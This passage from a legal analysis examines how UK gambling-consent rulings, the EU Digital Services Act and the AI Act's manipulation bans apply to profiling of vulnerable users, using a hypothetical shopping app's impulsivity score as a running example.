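On 21 April 2026, the Court of Appeal allowed SBG's appeal on all five grounds. In *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor*, Lord Justice Warby (2026) wrote that consent is an outward act and that the test for it is objective. A court asks whether the customer did something that signified agreement, and whether the request, the information and the general relationship between the parties made that act free, specific, informed and unambiguous. The customer's state of mind is irrelevant, as is any vulnerability that impaired his choice. The official summary, the Court of Appeal's *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026), repeats the point about vulnerability.

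Warby's main practical argument was that no company could comply with the High Court's test. Even if its forms were good, a customer might have an addiction it could not detect, or might be consenting at gunpoint, and the processing would then be unlawful. He also found the test obscure, because it measured the "quality" of consent on a scale with no units or threshold. He considered it unfair to SBG because RTM had never argued that his addiction invalidated his consent. The High Court judge had devised that argument herself, too late for SBG to answer it properly.

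SBG and Britain's data protection regulator, which had intervened in the case, both proposed as a compromise that a customer's vulnerability might matter if the company knew or ought to have known about it. Warby rejected this too. He reasoned that a court would have to examine the company's state of mind as well as the customer's, and that the company would have to prove either that the customer was not impaired or that it could not have known. Oddly, this means that even if an operator's model correctly identified a customer as addicted, the court would ignore it when deciding whether the customer had consented.

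The Court of Appeal also corrected the High Court for treating cookies as a source of the personalised marketing. The evidence was that SBG built its profiles mainly from customers' own transactions and did not use cookie data for the messages at issue. SBG could therefore still have built a detailed profile of a gambler who refused every cookie, from his bets.

### What the case leaves open

Warby suggested that processing might still breach the fairness principle if the company knew or should have known that a disability or outside pressure had compromised a person's ability to choose. A court could then consider whether the company had broken the Gambling Commission's code for protecting vulnerable people. He did not decide the point because RTM had not argued it. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) warned organisations that these remarks may allow a different line of argument.

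The problem seems to fit better under fairness than consent. Fairness concerns the company's conduct, so an operator that learned nothing troubling about a customer would not be at fault merely because he was secretly ill. It is harder to decide what an operator "should have known". SBG's marketing system had registered how much RTM gambled, but its safety system had not classed him as high-risk. One could say that the company did not know of his problem, or that it had all the evidence in its own records and failed to detect the problem because it set its triggers too high. A court that accepted the first view would reward operators for not looking for signs of problem gambling.

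SBG had also conceded that a gambling company cannot rely on legitimate interests to market to a problem gambler if it has "grounds to know" that he is one. The High Court made no finding on whether SBG had such grounds. Neither court decided RTM's claim that his data were special-category data because they revealed a gambling addiction. If that claim succeeded, ordinary tick-box consent would not be enough, because Article 9 requires explicit consent or another exception.

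The Court of Appeal sent the case back to the High Court, but on 28 September 2026 the Supreme Court gave RTM permission to appeal in part. The first issue listed in the UK Supreme Court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026) is whether consent is purely objective or has subjective elements.

### The duty to look for harm

British gambling operators must look for signs of harmful play. The charity GambleAware (2017) commissioned research into whether the industry's data could reveal markers of such play and help to reduce it. SBG's data scientists also used machine learning to find customers who needed intervention. In DataIQ's *Sky Betting & Gaming bets on data science to spot problem gamblers*, the company's head of data science said that better models would help to guide the operations and marketing teams. The same teams would use a propensity model, which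 would draw on much of the same data.

The Gambling Commission's code, as revised in 2022, requires online operators to monitor customers' spending, time spent gambling and patterns of play, among other indicators, from the moment they open an account. When an operator finds strong indicators of harm, it must stop marketing to that customer and offering them new bonuses. It must use automated processes to act on these indicators promptly, manually review each case and let the customer contest the decision. The manual review and the chance to contest resemble the protection in Article 22. Since February 2025, operators have also had to check for signs of financial vulnerability once a customer's net deposits exceed £150 in 30 days. SBG's old triggers were set too high for RTM to reach, but he would have exceeded this threshold quickly.

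Detection is unavoidably inaccurate. DataIQ put the share of English gamblers with a problem at about 0.5%. Suppose that a model correctly flags 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Then

P(problem | flag) = (0.80 × 0.005) / (0.80 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.995) ≈ 0.07,

so about 13 of every 14 flagged customers do not have a problem. This is tolerable if the flag leads to a phone call or an end to bonuses, because the 13 lose little. The same flag would be worth having for an operator that wanted to send larger bonuses, since it raises the chance of reaching a compulsive gambler from one in 200 to about one in 14. A flag that an operator creates in order to detect a disorder is also hard to keep out of Article 9, but British law has separate exceptions for safeguarding people at risk, which a marketing department could not use.

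The code is weak because customers may be unable to enforce it. In November 2026, the High Court dismissed a negligence claim that Luke Ashton's family had brought against Betfair's operator after his suicide. Tupikova (2026) reports in *High Court Dismisses Ashton Negligence Claim Against Betfair* that the court refused to turn the regulator's code into a duty of care. Evans (2026) adds in *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators* that the ruling narrows the circumstances in which an operator can be held to have known of a customer's disorder. Data protection law has its own test of fairness, so *Ashton* does not rule out Warby's suggestion, but a judge who doubted that operators should have known would find support in the ruling.

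Regulators have been lenient with gambling companies. In September 2024, the data protection regulator reprimanded SBG for using advertising cookies without consent over seven weeks in 2023, but found no evidence that it had deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers. Research by Swansea University's gambling centre found that 86% of UK-licensed gambling sites were in breach of the GDPR (Swansea University, *Nine in 10 UK gambling websites breaching data privacy law, study finds*, 2026).

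### Targeted gamblers in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the GDPR, so American claimants tend to challenge the targeting rather than the profile. In April 2025, the city of Baltimore sued the sportsbooks DraftKings and FanDuel under its consumer protection ordinance, alleging that they single out people with gambling disorders and use tailored promotions to keep them betting. The facts resemble those of RTM's suit, but users' consent to data processing is not the central issue. The harder question, which also arises under federal unfairness law, is whether gamblers could reasonably have avoided the injury. Sportsbooks can point to their deposit limits and self-exclusion tools, and the city can reply that loss of control defines gambling disorder.

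The SAFE Bet Act, a US federal bill that Senator Richard Blumenthal and Representative Paul Tonko introduced in 2024 and again in March 2025, would prohibit sportsbooks from using artificial intelligence to track individual customers' betting or to create personalised offers. The American Gaming Association, the industry's trade body, opposed the bill as an intrusion on the states, which already regulate sports betting. Without an exception for harm detection, the ban on tracking would outlaw the monitoring that Britain requires.

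### The shopping app's score under the GDPR

The impulsivity score is almost certainly personal data, and computing it is profiling. The company therefore needs a lawful ground, and consent is harder to obtain than the Court of Appeal's ruling might suggest. An objective test still requires the request to be specific and the customer to receive clear information. Warby cites *Leave.EU*, in which people who signed up for a political newsletter had not validly agreed to insurance marketing. By the same reasoning, "we use your data to personalise your experience" is unlikely to cover a score of someone's self-control. To ask honestly, the company would have to tell customers that the app estimates how impulsive they are and shows them more urgent offers when the estimate is high. Many people would refuse, but under current English law those who ticked the box at one in the morning, during a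 run of purchases, would be bound by it.

The company could try to rely on legitimate interests instead. But a score above 70 gives it reason to know that the customer has trouble resisting pressure. She could also cite SBG's concession about problem gamblers, though an impulsive shopper is not necessarily ill. The score would also weaken the company's case under the fairness principle, because it records the weakness that the company is using. If the company deleted the score but kept an implicit model, the customer would have to argue that it should have known what the model was doing. The company's A/B test results might help her, if she could get them.

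Articles 9 and 22 offer her less. The score alone is probably not health data under Article 9, and a ten-minute discount on a jacket is not a significant decision under Article 22. If the app also sold on credit, and promoted it most heavily to people who were falling behind on their rent, both the effect on her and the example in the authorities' guidance would make Article 22 much more likely to apply.

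Her best option would probably be to object under Article 21, because the company would then have to stop using the score for marketing and she wouldn't need to argue that she was vulnerable. She has to exercise that right herself, but a data protection authority can investigate on its own initiative, as Italy's did with the companion chatbot Replika. An app that used the score only to hide timers from impulsive customers would have a much stronger case that its profiling was fair and justified by legitimate interests. It would still have to tell them that it was profiling them, and they could still ask to see their scores.

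## The Digital Services Act and the design of platforms, 2020 to 2026

The Digital Services Act (DSA) places duties on companies, including several on the design of what customers see, whereas data protection law gives customers rights that they have to know about and use. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the DSA in December 2020, and it has applied in full since 17 February 2024.

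A service's obligations under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) depend on its kind and size. The recitals describe an *online platform* as a service that stores information for its users and also spreads it to the public at their request. Social networks qualify, as do marketplaces where consumers buy from outside traders. The heaviest duties apply only to very large platforms and search engines, which the Commission designates once they reach 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The legal scholar Steve Peers (2026) lists TikTok, X, Meta and the shopping sites Temu, Shein, AliExpress and Zalando among the companies concerned.

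| Provision | Services it binds | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Article 25 | Online platforms, except small ones | No interface that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their free and informed decisions |
| Article 26(3) | Online platforms, except small ones | No advertising based on profiling with special-category data |
| Article 28 | Online platforms open to minors, except small ones | A high level of privacy, safety and security for minors, and no profile-based advertising to users the platform is reasonably certain are minors |
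| Article 38 | Very large platforms and search engines | At least one version of each recommender system that works without profiling |
| Articles 34 and 35 | Very large platforms and search engines | A yearly assessment of systemic risks, and reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them |

A small platform has fewer than 50 staff and no more than 10 million euros in annual turnover or assets.

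### What Article 25 leaves to other laws

Article 25 resembles the ban on material distortion in the 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, but it does not mention an average consumer, and it covers decisions other than purchases. Its second paragraph removes much of this extra breadth by excluding practices "covered by" that directive or the GDPR, in the wording reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*.

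On a broad reading, that phrase covers everything within the scope of either law. Article 25 would then not apply to a shop that hurries a consumer into buying, because the directive governs its conduct. Nor would it apply to a service that adapts its interface to a user's weak points, because doing so requires processing personal data, which the GDPR governs. Article 25 would cover only manipulation that involves neither a profile nor a consumer sale, so it would hardly ever apply to systems that model users' weaknesses. On a narrower reading, the exclusion removes only practices on which the other laws have a specific rule, such as requests for consent to data processing. The ban would then apply to more practices, but the text does not require this reading.

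### What "special category" leaves out

Explicit consent can lift the GDPR's ban on using special-category data, but not the ban in Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act on using such data to target advertisements.

Article 26(3) stops a platform from selling advertisers access to people it has profiled as depressed, but not to people it has profiled as impulsive, indebted or lonely, because those traits are not special categories of data under the GDPR. The CJEU's broad reading of Article 9 of the GDPR narrows this gap where a trait is a close proxy for a listed category. In June 2024, for example, LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers target people in the EU by their membership of LinkedIn groups, after the Commission had asked whether membership could reveal sensitive characteristics. Debt is not covered, however reliably a system infers it, because the GDPR's list does not include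 financial circumstances. The ban also applies only to promotion that somebody pays the platform to show, so it does not cover an ordinary feed or the platform's own discounts.

### Minors, feeds and systemic risks

Article 28 is vague, but the Commission published guidelines on it in July 2025, which Eva Lievens, Vita Shala and Valerie Verdoodt summarise in *Just One More Video…* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). Under the guidelines, platforms should turn off autoplay and push notifications for minors by default, and should not expose them to endless scrolling or to notifications timed to win back their attention. The guidelines encourage platforms to protect adults in the same way, but do not require it. Lievens and colleagues connect this encouragement with the idea of universal vulnerability.

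Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer adults a version of their recommender systems that does not use the user's profile. A recommender system is the software that selects and orders what a user sees. Platforms need not make the non-profiled version the default, so the users who find the personalised feed hardest to leave must choose to switch. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to keep Facebook and Instagram users on the non-profiled feed once they had chosen it, instead of returning them to the personalised one. Meta said it would appeal.

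The Commission's largest cases rest on Articles 34 and 35. The systemic risks in Article 34 include any foreseeable negative effect on the protection of minors, and "serious negative consequences" to a person's physical and mental well-being, so harm to adults' well-being must be serious to count. One example in a recital is an interface that exploits the weaknesses and inexperience of minors "intentionally or unintentionally", which is broad enough to cover an implicit model of those weaknesses. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach.

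### TikTok Lite and the blue checkmark

In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain. The app gave users points, exchangeable for vouchers, for watching and liking videos, following accounts and inviting friends. On 22 April the Commission opened proceedings because TikTok had not assessed the risk of addiction, particularly for children, before the launch, and announced that it might suspend the scheme. TikTok suspended it two days later. On 5 August the Commission accepted legally binding commitments from TikTok to withdraw the rewards from the EU permanently and not to bring them back in another form. The Commission imposed no fine and did not have to decide whether rewarding people for watching is unlawful in itself.

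On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X 120 million euros, the first fine under the DSA. Only one of the three breaches concerned design. X's blue checkmark had once meant that X had verified an account, but X began selling it to anyone who paid. The Commission considered this deceptive because users could no longer tell which accounts were authentic. The other two breaches concerned X's archive of advertisements and researchers' access to its data. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. The US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X, and the Commission answered that it was ready to defend its position, as Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*.

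The case shows that the Commission will treat a misleading interface as manipulation, as consumer law had long treated misleading shops. Because the checkmark looked the same to every user, the case did not test whether Article 25 covers an interface that varies by user.

### Infinite scroll and autoplay

The European Commission opened wider proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024. Two years later, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) set out its first findings on compulsive use, which concern infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. According to the Commission, constantly offering new videos rewards users for scrolling and puts the brain into "autopilot mode", which may reduce self-control. The Commission also objects that TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on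 the app at night and how often people open it. It adds that TikTok's screen-time tools are easy to dismiss and that its parental controls require time and skill from parents.

The Commission wants TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommendations. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means.

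On 10 July 2026 the Commission made much the same case against Meta in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). It wants Instagram and Facebook to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and to base their recommendations less on engagement, meaning how much people watch, like and click. Meta may inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing before any final decision. In July the Commission was still separately investigating whether Meta's recommendations exploit minors' vulnerabilities and inexperience.

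Apart from the recommendations, these features work the same way on every user. The night-time figures might have shown TikTok which users were losing control, but the Commission did not have to prove that TikTok had looked for such people, or that it had put more pressure on them. A company can breach Article 34 by assessing the risk badly. That makes enforcement easier, but it also means neither case establishes much about the targeting of individual weaknesses.

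### How a feed follows a weakness

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's "For You" feed breached the Digital Services Act. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes", in which a user who watches videos about sadness, isolation or body image gets more and more of them. According to the full release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the algorithm treats repeated watching as a positive sign of interest.

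A simplified feed shows how little the software needs to know. Suppose that 5% of the videos are sad, that a user watches each sad one for 15 seconds and each of the others for 10, and that the feed fills every new batch in proportion to her viewing time in the last. If s is the share of sad videos in one batch, the share in the next is

s′ = 1.5s / (1.5s + 1 − s).

The share of sad videos in her feed rises to about 7% after one update, 29% after five and 75% after ten. For a user who watches every video for 10 seconds, it stays at 5%. The same rule applies to both users and no variable records that one of them is unhappy, but only she ends up with a feed of mostly sad videos. TikTok's real system uses many more signals and has mechanisms to limit this effect that this example lacks.

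TikTok's main safeguard against repetition, which it calls dispersion, avoids showing a series of similar videos on certain themes. Commission officials consider it ineffective. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reports their view that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. The investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and design experts. They chose material that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules, such as "what I eat in a day", because their objection was to the repetition. One official said they did not need the exact algorithm, which suggests that an authority can make a case against an implicit model from its outputs.

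To address this, the Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for and to stop using viewing time as a signal, as Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. In the simplified feed, dropping viewing time would remove the factor of 1.5, so the share would stay at 5%. But people also linger on things they enjoy, so the change would probably make some harmless recommendations worse. TikTok replied that the findings were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that it gives users direct control.

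In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) examined TikTok's risk assessment for 2025. In it, TikTok acknowledges that repeated exposure may harm people even when each video is permissible. But it gives a single rating to a broad category of engagement risks, which also includes extended use and social comparison. It rates the risk as medium-high before its countermeasures and medium after them. To support the lower rating, TikTok cites removals of videos that break its rules. Dispersion deals with videos that do not break the rules, so the removal figures are not evidence of whether dispersion works. TikTok also does not disclose how much repetition it tolerates.

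Better evidence may exist. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal review, which said that TikTok kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive changes intended to prevent repeated exposure. The group included a 16-year-old American who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His death alone does not show how the feed affected him. But comparing the control group with other users could show how far the changes reduced repetition, and whether they made the most difference for users who had been watching such videos the longest.

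In November, the Commission alleged that TikTok's feed responds to everyone's viewing in the same way and that this is worst for "vulnerable adults and minors". Even then, it did not allege that TikTok identifies vulnerable people in order to exploit them. That would weaken the case under a law about exploitation. It matters less under Articles 34 and 35, which require the company to consider what its system does to such people whether or not it meant to reach them.

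### Whether the findings will hold

By early December 2026, the Commission had made no final decision on addictive design or rabbit holes. The November findings were the fifth set against TikTok, after others on subjects such as advertising transparency and the privacy of minors' accounts. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) complains that the company has escaped far-reaching consequences and argues that the Commission could already intervene. The Commission's decision against X came seventeen months after its preliminary findings. At that pace, the Commission would decide on TikTok's scrolling in July 2027, on Meta in December 2027 and on the rabbit holes in April 2028, and the companies could then appeal.

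Companies that challenged the Commission's findings on addictive design would have a serious argument. Julian Morgan argues in *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that a sanction requires a rule clear enough for a company to foresee, and that Articles 34 and 35 mention neither infinite scroll nor autoplay. The Commission could have issued guidelines under Article 35(3) on reducing addictive design, but it did not. Morgan regards the findings as an opening position in a negotiation, in which the companies may offer commitments to avoid years of litigation. The TikTok Lite case ended with such commitments.

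For minors, the argument is weaker than it looks, because the guidelines on Article 28 have named these features since July 2025. Article 35 also lists changes to interfaces and recommender systems among the measures a platform may have to take, so no company could assume that its design was exempt from regulation. For adults, however, it is much less obvious that a duty to reduce risk requires a platform to switch off autoplay, and a court might well want the Commission to have explained this beforehand. The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would settle part of the question for children by prohibiting platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to them.

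### The shopping app as a shop and as a marketplace

If the company sells only its own stock, the DSA hardly applies to it. The catalogue is the company's own information, so the app is not an online platform, however many customers it has. Customer reviews probably would not change this, because the recitals exempt minor features that accompany another service, such as the comments section of an online newspaper. The company could keep timing its offers by the impulsivity score without breaking any of the provisions in the table. The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed in November 2026, would extend the design ban to all traders.

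If outside sellers list their goods in the app, it becomes an online platform, and Article 25 applies unless the company is small. But Article 25 excludes practices covered by the 2005 directive, including the countdown timer, which is a commercial practice aimed at a consumer. The customer must therefore still rely on that directive and its average-consumer test. Article 26(3) does not help her either, because it bans only advertising based on profiling with special categories of data, and impulsivity is not one of them. A seller may therefore pay to have its jackets shown first to people who score above 70. The company would have to stop targeting her this way if it built the score partly on health data, or if it was reasonably certain that she was under 18.

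The company's duties change more once it reaches 45 million monthly users. It must then offer a ranking of products that is not based on her profile. This may also free her from the timer, but only if the software that picks the timer counts as a recommender system. It arguably does, because the DSA's definition includes systems that decide how prominently information appears. The company must also assess how its timers affect people with high scores. That assessment must cover more than mental health, because systemic risks include negative effects on consumer protection as a fundamental right. The proceedings that the Commission opened against Temu in October 2024 applied a similar theory to game-like rewards in a shopping app. The Commission can demand the A/B tests, which a claimant under the directive has no express right to see, and independent auditors must check whether the company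 has met its duties.

A very large marketplace that deleted the score would still have these obligations, because the assessment must cover the system's effects, whatever its variables are called. But the company is accountable to the regulator for that assessment, and Peers notes that the EU's courts have yet to clarify whether individuals can sue a platform for breaking the DSA.

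## The AI Act's bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability, 2021 to 2026

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, applies to companies that supply or use AI systems in the EU, whether or not they run an online platform. It covers a shop that sells only its own stock, to which the Digital Services Act barely applies. Companies have demanding duties for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, must tell people that they are dealing with AI for some others, and face no special rules for most. Article 5 bans a short list of practices outright. Two of the bans, Article 5(1)(a) and (b), concern manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerability. A third, Article 5(1)(f), forbids employers and schools to use AI to infer people's emotions, even if they never act on the result.

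The shopping app is very probably an AI system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definition, which covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate predictions, recommendations or decisions, "for explicit or implicit objectives". A trained model that scores impulsivity fits this definition, as does one trained only to maximise sales. A rule that an employee wrote by hand, such as one that shows everybody a timer after midnight, probably does not.

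### From the 2021 draft to the law

Both bans changed a good deal between the European Commission's proposal for the Act in April 2021 and the final text of 13 June 2024.

| Element | Commission's draft, 2021 | Final text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques in (a) | Subliminal | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive |
| Vulnerabilities in (b) | Age, physical or mental disability | Age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation |
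| Link to behaviour | A system that acts "in order to" distort it | Distortion as the objective or the effect |
| Harm | Physical or psychological | Significant harm, including financial harm |

Several of the additions came from the European Parliament, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. The 2021 draft would probably not have covered the shopping app, because its countdown is visible, impulsivity is not in itself a disability, and an empty bank account is not a physical or psychological injury. The words "or the effect" matter most for implicit models, because a company that had only told its software to sell more could truthfully deny intending to distort anyone's behaviour. The final law also narrowed the bans in one respect, by requiring significant harm where the draft required only harm.

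The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission published the *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which explain each condition with examples. The guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission wants the bans to be read narrowly, because violating them interferes the most with other people's freedoms and carries the highest fines.

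Each ban applies only if all its conditions are met. An authority must show that a company supplied or used an AI system, that the system used a listed technique or exploited a listed vulnerability, that the system materially distorted behaviour or was meant to, and that the distortion caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. The authority must also show a plausible causal link between the technique or exploitation, the changed behaviour and the harm.

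### Techniques that count as manipulation

A subliminal technique works on people without their noticing. The guidelines' examples include images that flash past too quickly for the eye to register and sounds hidden beneath other sounds. A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information, for example when a chatbot imitates a friend's or relative's voice to scam someone.

Purposefully manipulative techniques are the broadest of the three kinds, and the Act does not define them. In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets them as techniques that are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, typically through cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances that make them easier to sway. A technique can qualify even if the person notices it, as long as they cannot resist it. One example is a system that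 tailors highly persuasive messages to someone's personal data or individual weaknesses, to the point of causing significant harm.

The Commission does not read "purposefully" as requiring that any human intended the manipulation. A system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they earn it better ratings during training. The Commission's reading would cover an implicit model that learns without instruction that timers work on tired people. The Commission exempts incidental manipulation if the provider took suitable precautions against significant harm. Its reading of "purposefully" makes sense, since software can manipulate without being instructed to, but it stretches the wording. A company could argue in court that a model with no concept of anyone's psychology has no purposes. The best answer would be that the Act's definition of an AI system allows for implicit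 objectives.

The ban does not cover lawful persuasion, which the Commission distinguishes from manipulation with two examples that involve the same technology. A business is persuading if it openly analyses its customers' emotions to support them better, but manipulating if it secretly infers shoppers' emotions to offer them products at higher prices when they are most likely to buy. The examples differ in secrecy and in whose interests the system serves. Even subliminal techniques can be acceptable if people know about them and freely agree, as in a language course that uses them to speed up learning. Advertising, including personalised advertising, is not manipulative in itself.

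### Vulnerabilities on the list and off it

Article 5(1)(b) protects people whose vulnerability is due to their age, a disability, or a specific social or economic situation. The European Commission interprets "vulnerability" broadly, to include cognitive, emotional and physical susceptibility, but the vulnerability must result from one of these three grounds.

For age, the guidelines describe a toy that uses AI to keep children playing by offering digital rewards and praise for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. The toy exploits children's curiosity and desire for rewards, and is likely to cause serious injury. The guidelines also describe a game that analyses each child's behaviour and delivers unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. For disability, they mention a therapeutic chatbot that exploits users' limited intellectual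 capacities to sell them expensive medical products. A website that blind customers cannot use does not exploit their disability, although it excludes them.

The social or economic ground is the hardest to apply. The Commission's main example is an algorithm that uses low-income postcodes to find people in severe financial difficulty and shows them advertisements for predatory financial products. The postcode is only a proxy, but it correlates closely with poverty. But the ban does not cover targeting by the model of someone's phone, the size of their city or how often they travel, because these facts indicate something about a person's means without identifying a vulnerable group. Cases between these examples are open to dispute. For instance, a retailer's model might combine two hundred weak signals, none of which reveals poverty by itself, into a prediction that reveals it as well as any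 postcode.

The Commission expects the ground of "specific social or economic situation" to cover mainly stable characteristics, but accepts that it can include temporary unemployment, over-indebtedness and migration status. Debt therefore receives some protection that it lacks under Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act, which is limited to special-category data. Loneliness is not covered, because people in any social or economic situation may experience it. A companion chatbot that exploited a lonely adult's attachment would therefore be banned only if it used a technique covered by Article 5(1)(a). Most of what Helberger and colleagues call digital vulnerability is also left out, because they hold that it can affect everybody.

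A company does not exploit a group just because biased training data happen to make its system work worse for the group's members. But if the company knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against people in such a situation, knows that significant harm is reasonably likely and does nothing about it, the Commission considers that exploitation too. The rule may discourage some companies from testing their systems for this, much as a court that accepted a gambling operator's ignorance would give the operator a reason not to check.

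### Distortion of a particular person's behaviour

Article 5(1)(a) takes its concept of material distortion almost word for word from the 2005 consumer directive, including the requirement that people's ability to make an informed decision be appreciably impaired. Article 5(1)(b) also requires distortion but does not require this impairment, because the people it protects are already less able to defend themselves. An authority applying it therefore need not prove how the system affected their reasoning.

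The normal test in consumer law is how the average consumer would react. For the AI Act, the European Commission starts from the average member of the group that the system targets. Where the manipulation is so personalised that an average is difficult to assess or not much use, an authority may consider the effect on specific individuals. This would help against an app that matches its techniques to its customers, because an authority could examine the effect on only those customers who receive a particular technique, such as a timer, or even on a single customer.

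No actual change in behaviour is needed if there is sufficient indication that one is likely. The evidence can include scientific knowledge and information about the system's real-life effects. The shopping app's A/B test provides information about real-life effects, but it shows only that a decision changed, not that it was impaired. This limitation matters much less under (b) than under (a).

### How serious the harm must be

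The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The European Commission judges whether it is significant by its severity, its context and cumulative effects, how many people it affects and how intensely, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts, and whether it can be undone. Bruises and passing discomfort are normally not significant, but a harm that is minor for most adults may be significant for a child.

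In one example from the guidelines, a music service recognises listeners' moods and recommends songs to match, while avoiding too many depressive ones. The Commission thinks significant harm is not reasonably likely, so the ban does not cover the service, even though it infers feelings as intimate as sadness and uses them to keep people listening. This conclusion depends largely on the limit on depressive songs. Without it, the service would resemble the video feeds that the Commission now accuses of leading sad users to ever more sad videos.

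The Commission's guidelines describe two similar companion apps. The first uses human-like features and emotional cues to make users dependent on it, which may lead to addiction-like behaviour and even suicide. The Commission treats this as an example of potentially significant psychological harm. The second also imitates a human and uses emotional technology to increase engagement, but it is unlikely to cause unhealthy attachment, so the ban does not apply. A designer would have difficulty telling which of the two she was building without knowing how her app affects users, because the listed features are so similar.

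Small repeated losses raise a different problem. Suppose that a customer opens the shopping app 20 times a month with a score above 70, that the timer raises her chance of buying on each visit by five percentage points, and that an average purchase costs 60 euros. With n visits, an increase Δp in the chance of buying and an average price c, her expected extra spending is

n × Δp × c = 20 × 0.05 × 60 = 60 euros a month,

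or 720 euros a year. Her loss is smaller than that if she returns some of the goods or enjoys them. But 720 euros is 5% of an income of 14,400 euros and only 1.2% of an income of 60,000, so the same timers might put one customer behind on her rent while another barely notices.

If the app has 50,000 such customers, they spend an extra 36 million euros a year. In the United States, the FTC could rely on a total like that. The Commission considers the number of people affected, but it requires the effects on individuals to be material and significant in each case, so many trivial losses are not enough, even if their total is large. Its criteria do allow an authority to add up one person's losses, because they include cumulative effects, and even short-lived, reversible harm can become significant if it happens often. An authority could therefore treat the customer's purchases as a single loss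 of 720 euros instead of twelve losses of 60. It would then need to find customers for whom that sum is serious, which should not be difficult among 50,000 people, and show that the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm.

Foreseeability also limits the causal link. A company is not responsible for harm caused by events in a person's life that it does not know about and cannot control. The guidelines give the example of a user who becomes depressed for reasons unrelated to the system. The company can also point to preventive measures, such as clear disclosure and user controls. The Commission says a system's opacity may affect the conclusion on causation but does not explain in which direction, though it would be odd for opacity to help the company.

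### The shopping app and the missing ground

Article 5(1)(b) does not list impulsivity as a ground, but impulsivity may be due to something that is listed. Teenagers are on average more impulsive than adults, and impulsivity is a symptom of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), which may amount to a disability if it is a long-term impairment that hinders someone's participation in society. The economic ground might cover a person who buys hastily because a debt collector has left her in a panic. None of the listed grounds covers a healthy, solvent 40-year-old who has always been impulsive.

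The app does not record why a customer is impulsive, so the authority would have to work it out from the statistics. Suppose that 5% of customers have a condition that counts as a disability and makes them impulsive, and that 40% of these customers score above 70, compared with 10% of everyone else. Then

P(condition | score above 70) = (0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.17.

A high score raises the probability of the condition from 5% to 17%, so about five of every six high-scoring customers do not have it. The authority could argue that the score is a proxy for disability, as a postcode can be for poverty, and the company would reply that the correlation is too weak. The authority might do better to bring its case only for the customers who have the condition, since the ban also protects individual persons, and to show that the company knew or should have known that its score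 singled them out.

For everyone else, the case depends on Article 5(1)(a). The European Commission says this ban can cover weaknesses not listed in (b) if a purposefully manipulative practice exploits them. The countdown is visible and true, so it is not deceptive in the ordinary sense, and it is hardly subliminal. But the customer cannot see that the app chose this moment because she is bad at waiting. This is very close to the example of hidden emotion recognition that finds the right moment to raise a price. The app infers a trait instead of an emotion and offers a discount instead of a higher price, but the secrecy and the timing are the same. On balance, the app's technique probably counts as manipulative. The authority would still have to prove that it appreciably impaired her decision and that her losses were significant, and the company has a reasonable chance of winning on both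 points.

It could also improve its chances by telling customers about the score. Under the guidelines, disclosure counts in favour of treating a practice as persuasion rather than manipulation, though a notice that people skip at one in the morning does little to restore their free choice.

Article 5(1)(c), the ban on social scoring, is also relevant because it does not require significant harm. It covers systems that classify people over time by their social behaviour or by inferred or predicted personality characteristics, which fairly describes an impulsivity score. But the score must also lead to unfavourable treatment that is either unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behaviour, or that occurs in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from. The app uses shopping data to sell things, so the contexts match, and the company would say that a discount is favourable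 treatment. A customer might answer that the app puts pressure on her that it doesn't put on calmer people, merely because she shops fast. That argument has some force, but it would be a new use for a ban that legislators aimed at social control and unfair exclusion.

### A ban on the inference itself

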